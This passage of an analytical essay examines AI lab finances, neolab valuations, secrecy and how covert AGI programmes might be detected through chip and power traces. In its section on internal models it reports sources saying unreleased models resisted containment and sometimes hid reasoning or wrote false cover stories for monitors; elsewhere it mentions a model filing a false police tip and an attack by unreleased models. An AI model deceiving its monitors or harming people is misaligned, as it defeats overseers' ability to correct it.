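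Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computers. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue is about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's bill. The payments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year. To keep compute at its second-quarter share of revenue, Anthropic would need to average about $220 billion a year in revenue over that period, more than three times the current rate. OpenAI reportedly had more than $665 billion in commitments in July. For both companies, total commitments are about 13 times a year's revenue.

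Anthropic replies that it is growing fast enough. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, and long contracts should replace the expensive short-term compute that caused its loss. It also has time, because its funds would cover the first year's commitments three times over. They total about $226 billion, counting what it held in September and the roughly $79 billion, before fees, that it received from the public offering.

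But the same sum covers only about half of what is due by 2030, so customers or new investors will have to provide the rest. A lab with too much compute could try to rent it out, but if demand for AI disappoints, its rivals will probably have spare computers too. The reply is convincing for about the next two years, and after that it depends on continued growth. A lab in this position also has a strong reason to keep racing, since a long slowdown would leave it paying for computers that earn nothing.

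### Pressure to release models

A company that must pay such bills may release a model before it is ready. Selling shares to the public could add to the pressure, because investors see new results every quarter and can sell the same day. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The company listed this as a risk to its business, but its commercial interests would also tempt it to continue development.

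Anthropic designed its unusual structure partly so that angry shareholders couldn't outvote the founders or replace the directors whom the trust elects. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, so the delay was at least a small surprise.

The structure protects managers who want to be careful but does much less to stop those who want to hurry, especially if Mowshowitz is right that the trust is better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. It also doesn't change what the company owes for compute. Labs owned by rich companies have less need to sell each model quickly, but Google's rushed reply to ChatGPT suggests that fear of losing an old business can also make them hurry.

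### Governments and courts

A large lab is easy for a government to find and punish. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August and found that the government had retaliated against it, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and said customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

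So far the dispute has not visibly hurt sales, which more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. Anthropic earns enough from businesses to lose a government customer and still pay for the lawsuit, which a team of thirty people probably couldn't do. But money would offer little protection if the government went further, and Nolan highlighted possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus.

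Lawsuits over harm are harder to plan for. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a murder investigation in July 2026, according to ABC News. A company with $146.6 billion can pay for mistakes of that size. Victims of a disaster too large to insure could recover more from it than from a small firm, but its money would still run out.

### Staff who leave

Large labs train people who may later compete with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the prospectus lists the loss of key staff as a risk. A public listing makes it easier to pay employees in shares, because they can check the value every day. But once employees are free to sell, those shares can also make them rich enough to leave.

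The lab's defence is that people who leave can't take its computers, customers or trained models with them. A researcher who knows how to train a frontier model still needs compute, and the companies that have the most have already reserved much of the supply for years ahead. As models take over more of the research, each departure may also matter less. But the lab then depends more on models whose work it may struggle to check, and Anthropic told investors that misbehaving models could undermine its research or corrupt the training of their successors. Until models can replace the best researchers, a few people who know which experiments are worth running may save a new firm much of the money their old lab spent finding out.

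## The case for small teams

Several researchers who left the large labs have started their own firms, which investors call "neolabs". Some raised a billion dollars or more before they had anything to sell. The case for backing them is that the large labs have enough computers but lack a necessary idea, and that a few dozen strong researchers with no customers to serve could find it first.

### Why an idea might beat a bigger computer

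Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*. By his account, AI researchers spent roughly 2012 to 2020 trying things to see what worked. From 2020 to 2025 they mostly scaled up pretraining by putting more data and compute into bigger models. Companies loved this low-risk way to spend money because they knew a larger model would be better, whereas a research project might produce nothing. But training data is finite, and Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

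Sutskever thinks the most basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people, meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to something unfamiliar. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models resemble the first. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but doesn't make the mistakes that models make. So a brain can learn far more from each example, but nobody has shown how to do this on a computer.

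Small groups have had ideas this big before. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton used two graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom. But the eight researchers who published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 worked at Google, and OpenAI then built its GPT models on their design. A handful of people can evidently have such an idea, but they may work for a large company, and others may profit from it.

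Events since the interview mostly count against Sutskever. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in the year after he spoke, and the models behind that rise came from the large labs. New ideas may explain part of it, which would fit his view of how progress happens, but would also mean that the large labs are still finding ideas themselves.

### Four technical bets

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco firm founded in late 2025, wants to train AI with less data and compute. Its co-founder Asher Spector argues that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The firm is also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Spector thinks even 10% more performance per chip would be very valuable. Anthropic's accounts suggest he is right. Judging by its revenue and compute efficiency,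 the company spent about $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If all its chips had done 10% more work, it could have bought the same output for about $5.1 billion. Flapping Airplanes could therefore make good money without building AGI. But it plans to sell its technology to other companies, and those with the most chips would save the most.

Another bet is on models that keep learning after deployment. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. It can consult a document during a conversation but retains nothing from it afterward, whereas a new employee gets better at a job by doing it. Sutskever told Patel that SSI's model would learn from deployment. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) cites unnamed experts who think SSI has found a way to update a model's parameters while it reads. Earlier attempts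 to do this made models forget things or lose their safety restraints.

The Globes account is partly speculation, but the technique would matter if it worked, because a developer could improve a model without paying for another huge training run. It might help the large labs more than SSI, because a model that learns on the job learns most from doing many tasks, and SSI has no customers. The experts also expect such a model to be safer, which seems doubtful because a safety test before release covers only the parameters at that time, and they would change as the model worked.

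David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, wants AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Silver's firm, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build digital environments where AI can learn much more this way. He calls human data a fossil fuel, according to *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Simulated experience, by contrast, never runs out. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, while a simulated factory would teach the wrong lessons wherever its designers had misunderstood the real one.

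Long tasks are also difficult for this approach. Sutskever explained to Patel that in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until someone grades the finished attempt. A "value function" estimates how well the attempt is going along the way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. If a model can tell after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, it can learn to avoid that approach without finishing the attempt.

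Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will never reach human level. His Paris firm, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which predict how a physical situation will change. A robot with a good world model could foresee that pulling out the bottom box would bring down the stack, and so take the top box first. Such robots could open up the market for physical work. AMI doesn't expect to sell a product for about five years.

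### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and had helped to remove Sam Altman as its chief executive in November 2023, a decision that lasted only days. He left the following May. In June 2024 he announced SSI with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune (2024) called the attempt to remove Altman a mutiny). The founding statement of Safe Superintelligence promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to insulate both from short-term commercial pressures. By "safe", Sutskever meant safe in the way that nuclear engineers use the word, as opposed to content moderation, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

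He also said SSI would not build products along the way. This frees it from the pressure large labs face to release models early, and lets it use all its compute for research. But SSI also gives up revenue and the evidence that paying customers provide.

Investors put $1 billion into SSI in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* The valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, although SSI had published nothing. If the $32 billion included the new money, the later investors got about 6% of the company. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

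On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced that it had invested in SSI. It did not disclose the amount, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to Verdict, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. NVIDIA (2026) said it entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". SSI expects to use the money to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. Levy wrote in a post that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

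Nvidia's private look at the research is better evidence than the enthusiasm of a fund that has seen only a presentation, because Nvidia employs people who can judge such work. But Nvidia has not disclosed what it saw, and it profits when SSI buys chips.

A month later Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first model within days. Globes also reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. But by 14 November, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch gave SSI a 5% chance of releasing one before the end of the year, and a 42% chance of still having shown nothing by the end of 2028.

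Sutskever has become less strict about releases. He told Patel that even a "straight shot" to superintelligence could involve gradual deployment. Until SSI deploys or publishes something, outsiders can't tell whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities.

### How the new firms compare

The table compares SSI with five other new firms. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop.

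| Firm and founder | Money raised | Valuation | Released so far | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | about $8 billion | $32 billion in April 2025 | nothing | can go straight to a safe superintelligence |
| Thinking Machines Lab (Murati) | over $2 billion | in talks at $40 billion or more | Inkling models and Tinker, a product for businesses | can build AI that customers adapt to their needs |
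| Flapping Airplanes (the Spector brothers and Aidan Smith) | about $1.2 billion | $6 billion in October 2026 | no product | can train AI with less data and compute |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion in April 2026 | nothing | AI can learn from experience without human data |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | $1.03 billion | about $3.5 billion in March 2026 | no public model | human-level AI needs world models |
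| Discovery Loop (Dean) | first round still open | none yet | no model of its own | can automate machine-learning research |

Thinking Machines is the only one of the six with a model that outsiders can test, and the results are poor. In October 2026 its models Inkling and Inkling-Small scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch (2026). The firm was nevertheless negotiating a new round of $1 billion or more, at a price that valued it at no less than $40 billion without the new money (The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*). Investors may value its business prospects, since it can adapt mid-tier models for customers without reaching the frontier. SSI has no score because it has not released a model.

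Discovery Loop may not be trying to build AGI. FutureSearch expects it to run automated experiments using other companies' frontier models, which would make it a customer of the large labs. But a system that automates machine-learning research can also be used to train models, so Dean's firm could become a competitor later.

SSI has about 50 staff. FutureSearch could confirm only two who had held senior posts at the three biggest labs. It expects SSI to have three by August 2027, compared with 12 at Discovery Loop, seven at Ineffable, six at Thinking Machines and two at AMI. SSI's secrecy probably hides some of its people. Even so, SSI has raised the most money of the six and is relying on very few people to spend it well.

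### What investors buy

Investors in a firm without a product rely mainly on its founders' record. Sutskever contributed to AlexNet, to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, to the GPT models and to OpenAI's first reasoning models. This is good evidence that he can recognise a promising idea early, but weaker evidence about what he can do with 50 people, because his later successes relied on the staff and computers of Google and OpenAI.

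Silver's record outweighed a poor pitch. He spoke to one venture capital firm for half an hour on Zoom, without slides or a memo, and said that AI would one day run even a toaster. An investor on the call found the pitch absurd and thought it raised more questions than it answered, according to Huxiu's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), a translation of a Forbes article. That firm was not persuaded, but others invested $1.1 billion, including the British government's Sovereign AI fund and the state-owned British Business Bank.

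Investors also get a small chance of a very large return. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures counted more than 63 neolabs in May 2026, with a combined valuation of over $300 billion. If one of them reached $1.7 trillion, Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, it would be worth more than five times what the whole group was worth in May. Early investors would gain somewhat less than this suggests, because the firm would have to sell more shares along the way, which would dilute their stakes.

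If the research fails, a larger company may still buy the firm for its staff. Vicarious, one of the firms on Barrat's 2013 list, raised about $250 million and sold itself to Google in 2022. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees get anything. On those terms, SSI's investors could recover their $8 billion from a $10 billion sale, less than a third of the 2025 valuation. But a buyer can sometimes hire the people it wants without buying the company, as Meta did with Gross.

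FutureSearch finds these investments puzzling because, if AI soon starts to improve itself, OpenAI or Anthropic will probably reach superintelligence before any neolab has a frontier model. Its forecaster concludes that neolab backers are betting that language models will stall and that a different approach will succeed ten or more years from now. That may be true of some, but Huxiu describes investors who don't need to believe this. They missed OpenAI and Anthropic and want a share of whatever comes next. They can sell that share at a higher price while demand lasts, even if the firm has poor prospects. A high valuation is therefore weak evidence that a neolab can build AGI.

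### How Ineffable reached $5.1 billion

Ineffable's valuation is weaker evidence still, because investors bought its shares at two very different prices. Sequoia and others first invested $11 million when the firm was worth about $55 million. About a month later, investors including Sequoia invested $1.1 billion in the firm, which was valued at $4 billion before the new money. The stake bought in each round equals the new money divided by the sum of that money and the firm's prior valuation.

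| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| New money | $11 million | $1.1 billion |
| Valuation before | $55 million | $4 billion |
| Valuation after | $66 million | $5.1 billion |
| Stake bought | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| Stake after both steps | 13.1% | 21.6% |

The first investors' stake shrank to 13.1% because the firm issued new shares in the second step. At the second price, the shares they had bought for $11 million were worth about $667 million, or 61 times as much. Huxiu reports a price difference of more than 70 times, which is the ratio of the firm's valuations before each step. The gain per share is smaller because the later valuation, $4 billion, includes the shares sold in the first step.

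Together the investors paid $1.111 billion for 34.6% of the firm. At that average price the whole firm was worth about $3.2 billion, but the newspapers reported $5.1 billion.

A fund that took part in both steps could have paid far less than the average. If it had put $10 million into the first and $100 million into the second, to use invented amounts, it would own 13.8% of Ineffable for $110 million, which values the firm at about $800 million. It could truthfully say that it had invested at a valuation of $5.1 billion and that most of its money had gone in at that price. A person familiar with the deal said that Sequoia also put most of its money into the second step.

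Founders like the larger headline valuation because it attracts staff and later investors, but it can be bad for the staff. Someone who joins after the announcement receives options to buy shares at a fixed price, which may be closer to the headline valuation than to the average one. If the price matched the headline valuation and a larger company later bought Ineffable for $4 billion, the options would be worthless. In the same sale, before accounting for any special rights, the first investors would receive about $520 million for their $11 million.

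Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, called this way of raising money a Sequoia scam, though he later conceded that the other top funds did it too. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, called that unfair. He said it had happened only five times in his seven years there, and that other investors chose to pay several times more than Sequoia would. Maguire has a point, since nobody forced the later investors to pay. But if Sequoia thinks the later price is too high, a job applicant can't take the headline valuation as Sequoia's estimate of what the firm is worth.

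### The need for a big computer

The main objection to small teams is that a good idea still needs a great deal of compute, which the team has to get from someone else. OpenAI's Stargate data centres are on track to draw about ten gigawatts of electricity. FutureSearch's median forecasts for the neolabs are far lower. The third column shows how many times more compute OpenAI would have at ten gigawatts.

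| Firm | Compute at the end of 2028 | OpenAI's advantage | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 0.9 gigawatts | 11 times | January 2032 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 gigawatts | 34 times | April 2031 |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 gigawatts | 48 times | January 2038 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 gigawatts | 63 times | October 2036 |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 gigawatts | 357 times | June 2039 |

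To match OpenAI, SSI would need an idea that made its compute 34 times as productive and would have to keep OpenAI from copying it. The dates are very uncertain, with FutureSearch's range for SSI running from November 2027 to July 2039. An architecture as unusual as LeCun's might also succeed in ways that tests of language models don't detect.

The gap in research compute is smaller than the table suggests, because a large lab uses many of its chips to serve customers. If OpenAI used three of its ten gigawatts for research, SSI would need a tenfold advantage instead. A team can also test an idea on a modest computer and look for a large one only when the idea seems to work. SSI says it did this, spending two years on research and then taking Nvidia's money when it thought the results were worth scaling up.

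That explains well how small teams can start, but they still come to depend on their suppliers. Nvidia has invested in five of the six firms in the first table. Google or its parent, Alphabet, has invested in at least four, including Discovery Loop, which also uses Google's cloud. In a separate deal, Nvidia announced that Thinking Machines would deploy at least one gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems.

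Huxiu reports that investors that sell chips and cloud services care less about price than venture funds do, because much of their money soon comes back as orders. Suppose SSI spent all of Nvidia's $5 billion on Nvidia's chips, which cost Nvidia 30 cents to make per dollar of sales. Nvidia would then have paid $1.5 billion for its stake. But this is a bargain only if Nvidia would not have sold the chips to someone else. If chips are scarce, as Spector expects, Nvidia gives up $5 billion in sales to other customers by supplying SSI.

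Competition between suppliers gives small firms some protection. SSI used Google's chips before the Nvidia deal, and a firm with promising research can look for better terms elsewhere. But both suppliers also sell to the large labs, and contracts can be short. Reflection AI, a neolab that has grown to about 230 people, rents compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At that rate, the $4.6 billion it has raised would cover about two and a half years of rent, with nothing left for other expenses. Even if SSI had not yet spent any of its $8 billion, the money would last a little over four years at the same rate, and SSI would then need another investor or something to sell.

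## The case for secrecy, and the fear of it

Safe Superintelligence keeps its research secret, but outsiders know that the company exists, who runs it and what it wants to build. Other AI work is harder to see. A stealth company may show the public nothing for months or years, a well-known laboratory may build a model that only its own staff can use, and a government may run a covert programme to build AGI and deny it. Barrat worried about all three in 2013. Stealth companies and unreleased models certainly exist, but nobody has published good evidence of a covert state programme. A well-hidden one would leave the public record looking much the same, so the lack of evidence counts against such a programme only to the extent that it would be hard to hide.

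### A stealth company in Beijing

Naive AI started in Beijing in February 2026. In September, The Information's *A Tsinghua Professor’s Stealth LLM Startup Hits $1.4 Billion Valuation* reported that the firm had raised $400 million in three rounds and was worth more than $1.4 billion, citing one person with direct knowledge. Its website then had one slogan in English but no product description or team photograph, and nobody at the firm had given an interview, according to 雷峰网's *7个月融4亿美刀背后，站着代季峰8人团*. The investors included Tencent, which also develops its own models, and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China. If the share price rose with each round, the investors own at least 28% of the firm.

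They could judge the team by its record as well as the slogan. The founder, Dai Jifeng, is an associate professor at Tsinghua University who had worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. 雷峰网 profiles a team of eight, several of whom had worked with Dai for years. Dai and two of the others helped write a paper that won the best-paper award at a leading computer-vision conference in 2023. Another member, Sun Peng, led a group at SenseTime that trained AlexNet in 90 seconds. All of this was public before the team went quiet, and an unknown team would have had no comparable record to show.

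Until the end of September, the public knew little about Naive beyond its name, its founder and, through a leak, its valuation. The firm then released Naive-N0.5-Flash, an open-weight model for coding and AI research that anyone can download and test. It has 309 billion parameters, and AI systems did much of the work on it, including writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, according to 金融界's *清华副教授代季峰创办的Naive.AI发布首个开源模型* (2026). Naive has not made public what it will build next with its funding.

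### What silence gains and costs a company

An unpublished idea may be the only thing a small firm has that a large one lacks. If the firm publishes it, a laboratory with thirty times the compute can put it to use first, as OpenAI did with Google's transformer. Naive has particular reason to worry if 雷峰网 is right that it skips pretraining and concentrates on the later stages of training. The large laboratories already have pretrained models, so they could quickly adopt a better method for those stages.

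Secrecy protects an idea only until the idea gets out. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, doubted that large AI organisations could keep software secret from capable people determined to get it. Staff also take what they know to their next job.

Bergal also thought that less openness would make recruiting harder. A researcher can't tell before joining a stealth firm whether its work is any good, and may leave after three years with no papers to show the next employer. Customers and investors also struggle to judge the work, because from outside, a stealth firm with a breakthrough looks the same as one without.

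Developers can get round this by showing their work privately to a few investors, as SSI did with Nvidia, though everyone else then has to take those investors' word for it. A famous founder can raise even more. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, raised $12 billion in a single round, thirty times Naive's total and the year's record for a new laboratory, according to 投中网's *最猛清华副教授，7个月融了27亿* (2026).

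### Models that only the staff can use

Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies, who said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some researchers want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

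OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. Neither company denied having such models.

Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Outsiders can check the Riemann proof without access to the model. Outside mathematics, Mills relies on anonymous sources and gives no measurements, so "far more powerful" could mean a few months of ordinary progress or a great deal more. The public test results used to compare laboratories probably understate the capabilities of both companies' models.

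Danger is a respectable reason to keep a model internal, but companies have other reasons too. A company can use the model for its own research while its rivals can't study it. An internal model also attracts less attention from journalists and politicians, at least until something goes wrong. The attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models, which supports Anthropic's point that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

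The company also loses outsiders' criticism, which reveals many of a model's faults after its release. This matters more if the most advanced internal models behave as Mills's sources describe, sometimes hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people who monitor them. If such a model fools the staff, nobody else can notice. Several employees also thought that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. The public learned this only because employees talked to a reporter. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the missing criticism without a public release.

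### What governments have put on record

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the idea had not yet significantly influenced US military or industrial policy.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name doesn't mark a technical advance. The office still supplies AI to the armed forces, including the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for command and intelligence work. But its website now names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who runs Maven. The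 public now has less information about a programme it already knew about, but this is poor evidence that a hidden one exists.

The US government also appears content to leave frontier models to private companies. In September, the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

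Chinese officials seem to have other priorities. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, says they are intent on spreading AI through every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that both industry constraints and Beijing's policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They also do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

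Chinese companies are more ambitious than this suggests. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the laboratory Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion, though it did not call for a slowdown. The government could still have a covert programme, so the warning is only weak evidence against one.

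Public statements can't settle the matter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how much risk secret projects pose among the questions researchers still need to answer.

### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

The obvious precedent for a covert AGI programme is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its secrecy began with physicists who feared a German bomb and withheld their results from journals. Leo Szilard was perhaps the first to hold back a paper, in February 1940, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). One benefit was keeping German scientists from seeing American results on graphite, which can slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. The Germans measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work well, and an American paper with the right answer might have corrected them.

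Graphite was only one of Germany's problems, but the example shows how secrecy can preserve a military lead. An AI developer could benefit in the same way if a rival were spending billions on a method the developer had already found useless.

The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the comparison, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies undermined the project's security. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, inferred from this silence that their governments were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

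The Manhattan Project had no trouble getting money. It spent about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak, but it had to convince only the president, his advisers and eventually a few leaders in Congress. A state can pay for a covert AGI programme in the same way, without a product or outside investors.

Hiding the programme would be harder now. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a proposal to gather chips and top researchers in a compound in the American desert. They point out that satellites could easily observe it, that it would be vulnerable to attack, and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

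### The traces of a hidden project

Chips are a good place to start looking for a covert AI programme, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. A covert programme would therefore need chips from companies that keep sales records.

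Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how far public sources can trace the world's frontier AI chips:

| Owner | Chips |
|---|---|
| A company that Epoch AI could identify | 15.7 million |
| Somebody in China | 1.12 million |
| Others, including smaller known companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

Epoch AI has matched 78% of the chips to a company, but it has identified the buildings for only about 15% of them. Its search for buildings covered only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could probably trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That many chips could hide a serious project, though they probably belong to many different owners.

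A million of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place would also draw about 1.3 gigawatts of electricity, based on the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) that 100,000 draw about 130 megawatts. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts. OpenAI's planned data centres would draw a thousand times that. Even AMI Labs, the neolab with the least compute in FutureSearch's forecast, would draw well over 10 megawatts by the end of 2028 if all its compute were on one site.

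The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more. But the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is training an AGI or answering customers' questions. To find out, investigators would need other evidence, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests suppliers' documents, news reports, social media posts and inspections.

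People leave traces too. Well-known AI researchers publish, give talks and announce new jobs, so colleagues would notice if several went silent at once, as Flerov noticed the physicists' silence. Scher and Thiergart list leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to learn of secret AI work. The fact that people spoke to Axios about Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that staff may talk readily when their work frightens them, though doing so would be riskier in a military programme.

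A covert programme on the scale of the leading laboratories would probably not stay hidden from a rival government for long. The public might learn of it much later, because intelligence agencies don't usually publish what they find.

### If the traces shrink

These traces depend on how much compute an AGI takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) warns that the training of dangerous AI would be much harder to prevent if it took only a few chips. Its proposed treaty would ban research into more efficient chips, partly because a data centre that used less electricity would be easier to conceal.

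Suppose, hypothetically, that training a dangerous model takes a one-gigawatt data centre today, and that better methods divide the power needed by three each year. Training the same model would take about 12 megawatts after four years and about 4 megawatts after five, which is well below what satellites can reliably detect. The power needed could also fall suddenly, because an idea that let a small firm like Flapping Airplanes compete with OpenAI could let a hidden project compete too.

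Methods that need less compute help open projects too. If the compute needed to reach a given level falls to a third each year, a project with ten megawatts will reach that level a little over six years after one with ten gigawatts, assuming they differ only in compute. A state that wants to lead the world in AI would therefore still need a large and visible project, unless it had a much better method that others lacked. But if a model is dangerous once it reaches a certain level, a hidden project could still produce a dangerous model six years later.

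### What rivals imagine

A government may also keep a programme secret to avoid alarming its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues' model offers some support for this, since teams in it take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. But those teams know the range of possible capabilities, while real governments have to guess and may assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium without verification would fail because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on.

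The Manhattan Project is again a warning, because several of its scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The project accepted, for example, a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations suggested that the actual risk was lower. The low end of Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is 10%, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

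Western observers have already misjudged China's AI. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and US technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that people could have predicted R1's performance from existing trends, and there is still debate about whether DeepSeek reported its training cost accurately. Observers misjudged R1 even though anyone could download it, and they could be much more wrong about a model kept secret.

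This kind of fear can reinforce itself. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder, and they worry that talk of a race could push China into one. If a state wants its AI to deter an enemy, the enemy has to know about the AI and believe in it. But revealing enough to be convincing means giving up some secrecy, and it may frighten the enemy into racing.

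A government can invite suspicion even without a covert programme. A Chinese analyst who visits the Pentagon's new website will find a Super Intelligence Office and the names of two officials. The office is probably doing what it did under its old name, but an analyst whose job is to spot an American AGI programme early has good reason to wonder whether this is one.

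## Whether the first developer keeps its lead and its profit

Secrecy can delay rivals, but a developer has to sell what it has built to profit from it, and competitors can study whatever it sells. On one view, they will match each advance within months, so prices will fall towards cost and the first developer will earn little. On the other, the first developer to reach AGI, or to have AI improve itself, will gain a permanent lead.

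Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, describes two possible outcomes. In "commodity convergence", open-weight models, which anyone may download, match the best models within 12 months. In "compounding frontier", the best models stay at least 18 months ahead. Watkins, who teaches at the business school IMD, is advising companies that buy AI. Convergence would be good for those companies, but the first developer's investors could lose most of the profit they hoped for.

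### How a follower limits the leader's price

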